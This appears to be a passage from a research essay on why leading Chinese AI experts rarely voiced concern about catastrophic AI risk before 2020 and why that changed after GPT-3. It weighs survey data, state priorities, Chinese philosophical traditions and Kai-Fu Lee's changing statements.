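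"Superintelligence Strategy", on how states might deter one another from building superintelligence, attracted only six Chinese articles. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" attracted 13, some of which appeared a year after the essay, prompted by his hedge fund's profits. "AI 2027", a scenario of a race between America and China, and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, attracted more than 20 each. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The author estimates that more than a million people read about each of the two most popular essays, mainly through technology and finance outlets and AI-focused WeChat accounts.

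In 85 per cent of the sources, the writer took no position on the essay's claims. AI Frontiers calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic, which seems right for the examples it gives. But a neutral summary isn't an endorsement, and Chinese technology sites have good commercial reasons to summarise anything famous in Silicon Valley.

The sources were much less faithful to what the essays say about China. Only 43 per cent mentioned US-China competition, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. The financial news service Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". According to AI Frontiers, editors and contributors probably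 made these changes themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and some sources discuss the passages openly.

Evidently, a writer in China in 2026 could describe the end of human control in detail to hundreds of thousands of people, as long as the writer did not make the Party the villain. It is harder to tell how much has changed, because Zeng, Chang and Schäfer studied AI articles in general from 2015 to 2018, whereas the 2026 study covered only articles about alarming essays. The second method will find alarm in any year, and in February 2015 it would have found Urban's essay.

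### Surveys that come close

No known survey asked AI experts working in China between 2016 and 2019 whether they feared losing control of advanced systems. The nearest substitutes are *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a worldwide survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017); *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a Chinese survey by Zeng Yi and Sun Kang; and *Survey*, a poll of students that Corvino and Li (2024) published in the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief.

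| Survey | When | Who answered | Main obstacle to using it for Chinese experts in 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers from many countries | Published answers about risk are not split by country |
| *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* | May–July 2021 | 1,032 Chinese participants, 63 of them with academic honours | It took place after GPT-3, and most participants were not AI experts |
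| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities | They were students, and ChatGPT was already well known |

### The 28-year forecast

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. About 21 per cent replied. They were mainly asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

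Some respondents gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years, while others gave the years by which it would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A group's forecast is the time at which its average curve reaches 50 per cent.

That point was 45 years away for the whole sample, 30 for respondents from Asia and 74 for North Americans. The gap was even wider between the two countries with the most respondents, with China at 28 years and the United States at 76, or roughly 2044 and 2092. MIT Technology Review's *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance* called the regional difference "hard to explain".

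Grace and colleagues counted respondents as "from China" if their undergraduate university was there, using this as a stand-in for country of origin. They note that many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere. A professor who, like Eric Xing, went from Tsinghua to Carnegie Mellon would count as Chinese. The 28-year forecast therefore comes from people who were educated in China and published at international conferences, wherever they were working in 2016.

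North Americans' forecasts were still nearly three times as long as Asians' after the researchers controlled for citations, seniority, gender and the form of the question. Citations and seniority made no clear difference. But the exact number of years is not very reliable, because it depends on how the question is worded. When asked when every *occupation* could be automated, Asian respondents said about 104 years and North Americans about 169. Asian respondents also expected it to take 109 years to automate AI researchers' own work, though a machine that does every task better than people would presumably do that one too. Europeans gave a shorter estimate of 80 years on that question.

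Even with these doubts, the survey weakens the theory that Chinese experts kept quiet about the danger merely because they thought AGI was far off. Americans expected human-level machines much later than the Chinese did, yet the loudest scientific warnings came from people like Stuart Russell in California. The Chinese forecast is also close to 2045, the year Huang Tiejun has long favoured, so his optimism may have been less unusual among his peers than it appeared at GAITC in 2017.

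A defender of the theory could reply that the leading scientists in Beijing were not the people who answered. They could also reply that 28 years is far enough away to ignore, since Tan Tieniu's assurance to the legislators covered thirty years. Both replies have some force, but the second changes the theory. It attributes the silence to a judgement about what deserves attention now, rather than to a belief that AGI is remote by international standards.

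Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an extract from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Seventy per cent thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run outcome of machine intelligence would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

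The published answers can't confirm that researchers from China shared this attitude, though that would be a natural assumption. About 30 per cent of all respondents came from Asia, and 30 per cent of the answers dismissed Russell's problem as unreal or unimportant, so it is even possible that nearly all the dismissals came from Asian respondents. A breakdown of these answers by country would be the best single piece of evidence about Chinese researchers' private views in 2016.

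### Scholars and the public in 2021

Five years later, Zeng and Sun did ask directly about existential risk. They released a 13-question survey in May 2021, distributed it partly through their WeChat contacts, and had 1,032 valid responses by mid-July. AI scholars made up 14 per cent of participants, and another 15 per cent worked in AI research and development at companies and elsewhere. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and unrelated occupations. The researchers also invited established scholars through BAAI and three national societies, and 63 participants held honours from these bodies, such as fellowships.

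The survey's designers defined strong AI as human-level AI and superintelligence together, with no requirement that the machine be conscious.

| Answer | All participants | Participants with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.51% | 69.35% |

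Of the groups in these surveys, the honoured scholars come closest to a sample of leading Chinese experts, and almost three quarters of them saw an existential risk. Concordia reports that neither WAIC nor BAAI held a session devoted to frontier risk that year. If the answers are even roughly representative, the lack of conference sessions did not indicate what scientists would acknowledge in an anonymous survey.

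There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The percentages for the honoured group suggest about 60 responses, so the gap between 72 and 68 per cent amounts to two or three people. People interested in the topic are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Someone who believes the chance of disaster is one in a thousand can truthfully answer that strong AI "poses" a risk. Many participants must have meant a mild risk, because large majorities also expected harmonious coexistence and wanted strong AI developed.

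People in AI were less convinced of the risk than people in other fields, though Zeng and Sun's text gives no figure for the difference. This matches the impression from the press and social media that worry about AI was more common outside the profession. The honoured scholars fit this pattern less well, as they were slightly more worried than the average participant, but their honours came from bodies that cover automation and computing in general as well as AI.

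Zeng and Sun also conclude that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, which would contradict the 2016 forecasts. They compare the 89 per cent of participants who chose a date up to and including "after 2120" with the years around 2109 to 2118 from a survey abroad. This comparison is invalid because a range that includes "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 89 per cent are everyone who expected strong AI at some point. Corvino and Li misread the same figure as meaning that about 90 per cent expected strong AI *only* after 2120. The most popular single answer was 2050, which is not far from what the China-educated researchers had said in 2016.

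### Students in 2024

Corvino and Li recruited their students through "Treehole", a pair of online forums, each open only to current members of its university, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and half expected it to become more intelligent than people one day. Only 17 per cent agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64 per cent disagreed. Forty-three per cent opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems and 35 per cent supported one, but 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

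The 2021 and 2024 surveys differ too much in their questions and samples to show that concern collapsed between them. In 2021, 68 per cent of Zeng and Sun's participants saw an existential risk, but they were asked about a superintelligence that the questionnaire assumed to exist. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about "machines with AI", which could include anything from a chatbot upwards. The students also had to give their WeChat identities to be paid, which may have made some of them careful in their answers. Corvino and Li acknowledge this problem, though they expect it to matter most for the questions about regulation and relations with America.

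Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students are less worried about existential risk than people in the West. A YouGov poll gives this some support, as 44 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But when Corvino and Li asked what was most likely to cause human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and natural disasters, and Americans surveyed by the research group Rethink Priorities gave nearly the same answer. The students were, if anything, more worried than Americans about AI's effects on them in everyday life. Among the students, 49 per cent had little or no worry about these effects, compared with 72 per cent of American adults.

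When the students ranked only the risks of AI, they gave surveillance and loss of privacy the most first places, and existential risk came second. How concerned they seemed depended a good deal on whether the alternatives were nuclear war and pandemics or misinformation and biased software.

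## Explanations for the late start

Between 2016 and 2019, hardly any leading Chinese AI scientist said publicly that strong AI posed an existential risk. In 2021, most of the honoured scholars who answered Zeng and Sun's questionnaire agreed that it did. Writers on China have suggested several explanations for the earlier silence. Most of these assume that China was very different from the West, which is only partly true.

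### How unusual was China?

AI risk was a fringe subject among Western machine-learning researchers too. The best evidence is the 2016 survey of researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML. Most respondents thought work on Stuart Russell's problem was less valuable at the time than other work in the field. Nobody seems to have counted the sessions on AI risk at those two conferences between 2016 and 2019, so they can't be compared directly with the Chinese programmes. But organisers who shared their colleagues' opinions would have had little reason to schedule many sessions on the subject.

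In 2024 Sheehan still called AI safety "deeply contested" around the world. Scientists disagreed about whether powerful systems could ever threaten humanity, and some policy specialists saw the subject as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing software.

The West had a few leading scientists who had been warning about catastrophe for years. It also had organisations outside the conferences, such as the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley, that worked on the danger full time. The typical American researcher ignored the subject, as the typical Chinese researcher did, so a good explanation has to explain why China lacked such a minority.

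The difference in the size of the two countries' AI workforces may explain part of the gap. According to figures Tan Tieniu cited in 2018, the United States had about 17 times as many AI professionals as China. If the same share of each workforce had spoken prominently about catastrophe, the United States would have had about 17 such people for every one in China. The estimates are rough, and China probably had a larger share of the world's leading scientists than of the world's AI workforce. Still, there would have been some gap even if researchers in both countries had been equally worried.

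### Laboratories that taught machines to see and listen

One possible explanation is that Chinese researchers worked mostly on recognising faces and transcribing speech, so a machine with general intelligence may have seemed too remote to worry about. No prominent writer appears to have argued this at length about the years before 2020, but official documents give it some support.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council ranks China second in the world for AI papers and patents and claims that the country leads in voice and visual recognition. It also admits that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms. A government has more reason to boast in such a document than to invent weaknesses, so it is fairly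 credible that China was strong in perception and weak in theory.

A face-recognition program has no plans of its own and fails only by making mistakes, so the people who build such programs naturally worry about mistakes. This would explain why Zhou Zhihua talked about reliability at the 2016 robotics summit. It also fits the safety research that Chinese laboratories later produced. According to Concordia AI's summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, by 2023 these laboratories had done internationally notable work on robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile conditions), and several had studied interpretability extensively, particularly in computer vision.

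The explanation fits researchers' expectations less well. In 2016, researchers educated in China gave much earlier dates for human-level machines than Americans did, so many of them did not think general systems were remote. Official ambitions also went beyond perception. The State Council wanted researchers to combine human and machine abilities until learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also wanted brain-inspired computing, the approach Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi favoured.

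Huang's case raises another problem for the explanation. If researchers were calm because their work was far from general AI, those closest to it should have been the most worried. Yet Huang wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself and was mostly cheerful about it.

These objections don't rule out a narrower version. Perhaps researchers believed that general AI would come but had never used a system that gave them a reason to think about its dangers. GPT-3 changed that in 2020, and Chinese organisations were soon building large language models. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang's institute BAAI was one of the first. Huang also coauthored the 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, so his experience with general models and his published concern came at about the same time. One case can't show that the experience caused the concern, especially as GPT-3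 also worried researchers who hadn't built such models.

### Nowhere to take the subject

A second explanation is that China lacked the organisations that sustained interest in the subject in the West. When most computer scientists weren't interested in AI catastrophe, these organisations paid people to think about it, held meetings and found audiences for worried scientists. A Chinese researcher with the same worry would have had to pursue it alone, taking time from work that led to promotion.

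Singer and colleagues come closest to this view, although they set out to explain why concern rose, not why it had been low. They argue that international statements and summits made AI safety a legitimate possible priority for Chinese policymakers, though one that still ranked behind economic growth.

If a lack of organisations explains the late start, early warnings should have come from scattered individuals and had little effect, and concern should have become visible soon after someone began to organise it. Both happened. Zhou Zhihua's 2018 essay did not start a research programme. In 2023 Concordia AI helped to arrange a full day on AI safety at the BAAI conference, and many well-known scientists had views to share.

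A project in Beijing comes close to an experiment. In late 2017 the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles, began to bring Chinese philosophers together with AI scientists. *Context and Inquiry*, which opens the introduction to a book from the project, describes dialogues and workshops held over 18 months. The organisers asked how the essence of humans, nature and machines was changing, which ethical framework should govern relations between people and machines, and which human values AI should learn. They also asked how AI might affect Chinese philosophy.

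None of these questions was about catastrophe, but some of the philosophers wrote about it. CITIC Press published the Chinese book in February 2020, before GPT-3. The centre's director edited an English edition, *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song 2021), which includes nine essays from the project. So an organisation with funding and a venue could get well-known Chinese thinkers to discuss existential risk before 2020. This evidence is limited because the organisers chose people willing to think about AI, and the essays in the English edition are by philosophers, not by the scientists who took part.

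Foreign AI safety institutes also seem to have given Chinese experts something definite to ask for. The British and American governments announced theirs only in November 2023. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, spoke on a panel at the BAAI conference, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might set one up. In the following months different groups seemed to be bidding to become the Chinese institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. China's counterpart, a network of existing institutions, was launched in Paris in February 2025.

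*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that having few forums also left some experts' views fuzzy, as though nobody had tested them in the sort of argument common on LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk for years. For example, the 2021 paper by Huang and his colleagues proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then says a paragraph later that this would be extremely difficult, an inconsistency that a few critical readers would probably have caught.

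A lack of organisations may have kept concern low, but low concern may also explain the lack of organisations, because people set up institutes on subjects they already care about. The Berggruen project and the events of 2024 suggest that organisations had some effect of their own, since Chinese discussion followed foreign initiative in both cases.

The claim about donors is much weaker. It needs examples of Chinese researchers who wanted to study loss of control and couldn't find the money, and none are known. Money was officially available. In its 2017 plan, the State Council promised to support original research on questions where scientists had not reached a consensus, and to encourage think tanks to study major questions about AI. A researcher could have applied under either heading, though officials might well have preferred other applications.

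### Growth first

A third explanation is the state's priorities. The state set economic growth and catching up with the United States as the main purposes of AI, and it used the term *anquan* mostly to mean political and national security. Scientists who depended on the state for funding and standing had little reason to study frontier AI risk, which fit neither priority.

Sheehan writes that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often invoke an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The reasoning is that a country is vulnerable if it depends on a rival's technology, and finds it harder to defend itself if it is poorer than its rival. On this view, slowing AI down for the sake of safety would make the country less safe.

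The State Council's plan had a timetable of the kind one would expect from people who believed this.

| By | Standing in AI | Core AI industry | Rules and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and an ability to assess and control AI security |
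| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

The State Council sets figures for its economic targets but not for its safeguards. The risks it names are changes in employment, challenges to law and social theory, violations of privacy, and problems in international relations. It tells officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Neither the named risks nor these priorities include loss of control over a very capable machine.

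The State Council comes closer in one phrase, promising that China will study major international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". It doesn't define robot alienation. The term could refer to robots that turn against their makers, but "alienation" is also a standard Marxist term for people losing control of what they have made, or becoming estranged from it. The phrase takes up only a few words in a very long document. Scientists could have quoted it as official justification for studying loss of control, but there is little sign that any did.

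The plan also has a section on public opinion. Officials were to use old and new media to publicise progress in AI, so that its "healthy development" would become a consensus in all of society. The aim was to build support for AI, and a famous scientist's warning about extinction would not have served it.

Sheehan's reading of *anquan* in the official phrase as a reference to national security fits the 2017 plan well, since the State Council also asks for research on how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets. A reference to content control fits less well. In 2017 no widely used system could write fluent political essays, so officials had little machine-written text to censor. They did worry about algorithms that chose what people read, as the People's Daily attack on Toutiao shows. But the State Council was more interested in using AI for control, and hoped it would detect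 changes in people's "group cognition" and psychology and so help keep society stable.

The evidence for content control is much stronger for later years. Singer and colleagues call "content security" the immediate priority behind the rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. In 2025, China Media Project asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend cultural exchange programmes for Uyghurs. Two replied with stock statements about the government's good work and recommended nothing. The third suggested some programmes but also praised the government's efforts.

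These examples make it hard to attribute the silence to the state's priorities alone. Officials were still enforcing political limits on AI in 2025, yet by then leading Chinese scientists were discussing loss of control on the main stage at WAIC. Growth also remained a priority. Singer and colleagues write that by 2023 the leadership had put more emphasis on AI innovation to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and that the final rules on generative AI that July were less restrictive than the draft. Concern about catastrophe was rising quickly in the same months, when scientists should have become quieter if the pursuit of growth had been enough to silence them.

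The state's priorities help explain where public money went and why no official body worked on frontier AI risk before 2020. They may also explain why a small group of worried scientists stayed small, but not why it later grew.

### Waiting for the leadership

A related explanation is that experts in China avoid subjects on which the leadership has not spoken, out of fear or at least prudence, because the official line may turn out to contradict them. In its strongest form, the explanation is that a professor who hopes to sit on advisory committees will avoid discussing loss of control over AI after noticing that official speeches never mention it, even if nobody has made a threat.

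*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* partly supports the idea that political caution kept experts quiet. It says that shrewd people in China generally don't voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat an official message without believing it. But it also says that intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment on their own fields when the leadership has not settled on a view. If that is right, official silence before 2020 should have made the subject safer to discuss.

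The order of events also counts against the explanation. Zhou Zhihua published his warning in 2018. Andrew Yao raised AI safety in talks from about 2020, and Gao Wen and his colleagues wrote in 2021 that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Xi Jinping's initiative, which called for keeping AI under human control, appeared in October 2023, four months after BAAI's full-day forum. Sheehan also describes concern building among elite scientists before it reached the top policy circles. The ministry committee's norms of September 2021 came before Xi's statement, but an expert body wrote them.

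China's leadership had said a little about AI safety before 2020. In 2017 the State Council said it wanted "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and from then on a cautious scientist could quote it.

Reluctance to contradict the leadership explains the early record better than reluctance to discuss the risks at all. In 2017 the leadership wanted a consensus in favour of AI development, and in 2019 vice-minister Li Meng told the first BAAI conference that people who expected strong AI soon were frightening themselves. Experts could have concluded that asking for safer AI was acceptable but asking for less AI was unwise. Most of the early texts fit this pattern. The Beijing principles called for research on the risks of superintelligence, and Gao's paper is about technical countermeasures. The exception is Zhou Zhihua, who told serious researchers not to touch strong AI at all.

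Silence is hard to use as evidence, since a scientist who decided to say nothing left no record of the decision. Zhou Bowen, formerly of JD.com, says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but he began to speak publicly about safety much later. He may have been cautious, he may have spent years thinking about how to build AGI and not about what could go wrong, or JD.com may have seen no value in having him discuss the risks. The 2021 questionnaire raises the same doubt on a larger scale. Scholars admitted in private to a worry that few had voiced in public, perhaps because nobody had asked them.

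### Daoist immortals

One explanation is cultural. Bing Song, the director of the Berggruen Institute's China centre, writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about existential risks from AI, and that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help to explain why.

Her main argument is that none of these traditions puts human beings at the top of the universe. The *I Ching*, an ancient text that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, treats humanity as part of a trinity with heaven and earth. Buddhists regard people as one of many kinds of sentient being. Someone who grew up with these ideas would not be shocked to meet a being more powerful than humans. Daoist stories are full of immortals, and a digital mind could be seen as another.

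Song adds that the *I Ching* presents constant change as the normal state of the world, so an uncertain future need not feel like a problem to solve. She also says that all three traditions ask people to examine and improve themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore respond to talk of existential risk by saying that humans may be the real problem and can't create moral machines until they behave better.

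These are weak reasons not to worry. The immortals in Daoist stories did not compete with people for resources, and accepting change in general doesn't help people decide whether to accept a change that would kill everyone. But Song is explaining why people were calm, and even weak reasons can calm people, so the question is whether these did.

Her own book suggests that knowing a philosopher's tradition is not much help in predicting their view of AI. Li Chenyang, a Confucian, would admit AI to the moral order as a kind of companion. Gan Chunsong, another Confucian, is horrified by the idea of conscious robots that might set their own goals and use their superior strength to protect those goals. Gai Fei, who writes from the standpoint of religious Daoism, looks forward to superintelligence and wonders whether the immortals will one day include "Digital Celestials". Liu Fenghe, drawing on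 Buddhist teaching, says that conscious machines are impossible. Zhao Tingyang, who wrote in 2018 about the end of humanity, wants people to stop developing any AI capable of self-reflection.

Song acknowledges some of these complications. She says that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because AI in family life and elder care threatens relationships central to their ethics. She writes that many philosophers don't believe machines will surpass people, a reason for calm unrelated to humility before the universe. She also observes that human-centred thinking is still common in rapidly industrialising China. If so, Chinese engineers may be no closer to the thought of Zhuangzi, a Daoist philosopher of the fourth century BCE, than engineers in California are.

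Big Think (2025) published a reply to this kind of argument, excerpted from *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a book on China and AI. The *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese philosophical text, warns against "clever machines", and Confucians thought it better to transmit old knowledge than to create new things, but Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing. Europeans had religious fears too. One nineteenth-century German critic called it blasphemous even to wish to capture fleeting images with a camera, but Europeans took up photography anyway. Old texts are varied enough to support almost any prediction about how people will treat a new machine. The excerpt adds that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can serve business interests and national ambitions. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of these claims, but it does not show that they are false.

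The arguments of the scientists who dismissed the risk are the best test of whether Chinese philosophy explains the late start. William Yang Wang, Zhu Song-Chun and Tan Tieniu explained at length why people shouldn't panic, and none of them based their case on Confucius, Laozi or the Buddha. They argued, as American sceptics did, that existing systems were narrow and that hype was dangerous. Zhu did draw on Chinese tradition, but to find a way to control robots. Zhao similarly used the old idea of *tianxia* to design a political safeguard.

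Culture may therefore have affected how Chinese thinkers described the danger more than whether they saw one. In its 2023 summary, Concordia AI reports that several leading experts discussed frontier risk in terms of "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Chinese concept similar to the precautionary principle in European policy.

### Marx, bees and machines

Marxism is in one respect a more plausible influence on Chinese scientists than Daoism, because students at Chinese universities have to take courses in it. Yuan Wei, who taught at Sun Yat-sen University's School of Marxism in Guangzhou, gives a clear Marxist case against fear of machine rule in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021).

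He argues that people who fear being ruled by AI assume it is a kind of person with greater abilities. To show that it isn't, he relies on the Marxist idea of practice (实践), the deliberate activity through which people change the world and themselves. Practice has a purpose. Marx wrote that even the worst architect is better than the best bee, because the architect builds the structure in his head before building it in wax. Practice is also creative, and people know what they are doing while they do it.

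According to Yuan, AI has none of these qualities. It follows instructions, directly or through an algorithm that limits what it can learn. AlphaGo beat a champion without knowing that it was playing Go. A machine doesn't even have an animal's need for food, so it wants nothing from the world. Yuan concludes that AI can't practise, is therefore not human, and so can never surpass people in every respect or rule them.

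The last step doesn't follow, because a system can do enormous damage without being a person. Chen Xiaoliang had made this point on the popular-science panel in 2018, using the example of automatic trading. Yuan also says that a learning system can't handle a new kind of situation until someone gives it a new algorithm. The journal received his essay in October 2020, five months after OpenAI announced a model that could attempt many tasks from a short written description.

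In the second half of the essay, Yuan takes danger more seriously than his conclusion about machine rule suggests. He thinks the effects of AI depend on who owns it. Under capitalism, he expects mass unemployment and a small elite that uses technology to upgrade itself and control everyone else. He also expects capitalist states to build intelligent weapons, and perhaps combine them with nuclear ones, until humanity faces self-destruction. He says this is the real reason behind Hawking's fear of extinction. Under socialism, he thinks the remaining risks would be small and controllable. He concludes that China has an unmatched advantage in avoiding the dangers and should seize the chance to lead.

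A Chinese reader could accept all of this and still have good reason to be afraid. Weapons built in capitalist countries would also threaten socialist ones, so on Yuan's own account the danger to China depends on what happens abroad.

Yuan's essay is weak evidence for why the subject was marginal before 2020. It came out in February 2021, and Yuan was a young philosopher with no known influence on AI researchers. The 2018 panellists who said that machines lacked consciousness reached a similar conclusion without mentioning practice or the ownership of factories. The essay does show that a Marxist scholar could defend rapid AI development and dismiss the prospect of machine rule in one argument. That argument would have been convenient for officials, but nobody has shown that it was the reason scientists were calm.

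### A debate that foreigners missed

The last explanation is that the start was not very late. On this view, Chinese experts were discussing AI risk all along, and foreigners who couldn't read Chinese wrongly assumed they weren't.

Some Western observers have been unaware that Chinese experts discuss AI risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume that China has no such discussion, and quotes the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected no parallel conversation was going on in China. By then Chinese scientists had been discussing the risks publicly for at least two years, sometimes in English. Song similarly complains that Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI's threats rarely reached Western-language media.

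If the explanation were right about the early years, people who searched in Chinese should have found a large debate about catastrophic risk, but the debate they found was mainly about other issues. *An Introduction to Chinese Perspectives on AI Ethics*, an academic article, describes the Chinese discussion of AI ethics as no less intense than the Western one. That may well be true, but AI ethics also includes privacy, bias and responsibility. These topics took up far more of the WeChat articles that Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied than fear of catastrophe did. Concordia AI's staff read Chinese and had strong reason to look for early warnings, yet they described the experts who gave such warnings as exceptions.

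Foreigners did miss individual pieces, and even Ding came across Zhao Tingyang's essay only by chance. Yuan names Zhao as one of the people he is answering, so Chinese philosophers were reading and disputing one another's views on the end of humanity. The language barrier therefore hid a debate from foreigners, but only a small one.

### The timing test

Concern about frontier AI risk went from rare to common among leading Chinese experts between the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and the BAAI forum in 2023. A factor that was much the same in both years can't have caused the change by itself.

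| Suggested cause | 2016 to 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from general AI systems | No large general models in China | Several Chinese organisations were building them |
| Lack of organisations and forums | Few meetings touched on the subject | Concordia AI was active, and Chinese scientists signed international statements |
| Growth as the state's first aim | Yes | Yes, with more urgency after the pandemic |
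| Prudence about contradicting the leadership | Yes | Yes, though official texts now mentioned human control |
| Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Marxist ideas | Yes | Yes |
| The language barrier | Yes | Yes, with more translation into English |

Between 2020 and 2023, the factors in the first two rows changed a great deal and the others changed little. This is strong evidence against culture and language as complete explanations, and nearly as strong against the state's desire for growth.

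A constant condition can still matter if it determines how strong a shock must be before people react. Perhaps Chinese political caution or old habits of thought meant that it took ChatGPT to produce the alarm that AlphaGo had produced in a few Western scientists. The timing test can't rule this out. It only shows that supporters of the cultural explanation must also identify the shock, which then explains much of the change in opinion.

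Opinion in the West changed over the same three years. The world's first AI safety institutes were the British and American ones announced in November 2023. Since concern rose in both China and the West after ChatGPT, the simplest explanation for the rise is that everyone could now use a system that did many different things fairly well. Conditions specific to China better explain why its experts were less concerned to begin with and why they had so few places to discuss the subject.

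### Which explanations can be true together

The explanations about laboratories and organisations are the best supported, and the two problems they describe would have made each other worse. Researchers who had never worked with a general model had less reason to worry, and those who worried anyway had few colleagues to talk to.

The state's priorities probably explain part of both. Officials funded speech recognition, robots and chips, but not an institute on loss of control. This link is plausible and consistent with the 2017 plan, but proving it would require grant records, particularly applications that officials rejected. The milder claim that political caution kept experts from contradicting the leadership is compatible with all of this. It rests more on a general understanding of Chinese public life than on any known case of an AI scientist who kept quiet about catastrophe.

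The two intellectual explanations are harder to combine. Song's Daoist can accept that machines will surpass people and sees nothing terrible in that, whereas Yuan is calm because he thinks they never will. Each explanation could be right about different people, but they can't both be right about the same person. There is little evidence so far that either describes the scientists who built China's AI systems.

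## Experts whose statements changed after 2020

Concern about frontier AI risk may have spread among leading Chinese experts because some who had dismissed the danger changed their minds, or because some who had never discussed it began to do so. The number of worried experts would rise in either case, so an increase would not show that anyone had abandoned an earlier view.

Telling a reversal from greater urgency takes at least two dated statements by the same person. In a reversal, an expert first dismissed the danger and later warned of it. An expert shows greater urgency by mentioning the danger early and then raising it more often or more forcefully. A warning with no earlier opinion on record can only be reported as a first public statement, which may or may not reflect a change of mind. Of the nine well-known experts discussed below, only Kai-Fu Lee comes close to a reversal, and his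 case is incomplete.

### Kai-Fu Lee's quarrel with Musk

Lee, a former head of Google China who became an investor, wrote in a June 2017 New York Times essay, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, that the singularity was an interesting subject but not a pressing one. He said it might not arrive for hundreds of years, if ever, because nobody knew how to get from the best AI tools of the day to general AI. By general AI he meant self-aware programs that reason with common sense, know many subjects, and feel and understand emotions. That is a demanding definition, and a system could be very dangerous without having feelings. The threats he took seriously were mass unemployment, extreme inequality, and the dependence of poorer countries on China or the United States.

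He was blunter in a blog post from about the same time, which the news site Pandaily translated as *Kai-Fu Lee: I disagree with Elon Musk's "AI will destroy humanity"*. He wrote that talk of superintelligence and human extinction had no practical basis in engineering. He thought it was irresponsible for technology leaders to tell the public that AI would control or destroy mankind, because most people knew little about AI and might panic.

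Lee's main evidence was that other experts agreed with him. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that people outside the field mistook success at one task for general ability. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng rolled his eyes at the word "singularity". Geoffrey Hinton, according to Lee, expected no real progress towards "Super AI" within 50 years. But in June 2023 Hinton explained to the BAAI conference why superintelligence might come sooner than he had expected.

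Lee was still talking about other dangers in 2018, when he published his book *AI Superpowers*. IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about the book, lists the disruptions he hoped to avert: to the global balance of power, national economies and "human beings' delicate souls". *Episode 74* of the podcast Voices in AI introduces the book as being about job markets and how America and China compare.

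Lee proposed in late November 2023 that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety, according to Sixth Tone. He had launched an AI company that July. Until then, when he discussed AI's harms, he had focused on social problems such as deepfakes and bias.

Lee seems to have changed his mind about priorities, since he would be unlikely to want a fifth of the field's researchers working on something he considered a scare story. It is less clear that he changed his mind about the danger itself. He had already written in 2017 that scientists and think tanks should discuss AI safety/security issues, and much of his complaint was about alarming the public. Sixth Tone's 2023 quotes from him don't mention extinction or loss of control, and the fifth he proposed could include researchers working on deepfakes. The reversal would be complete if he had also said that superintelligence was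 a realistic danger after all.

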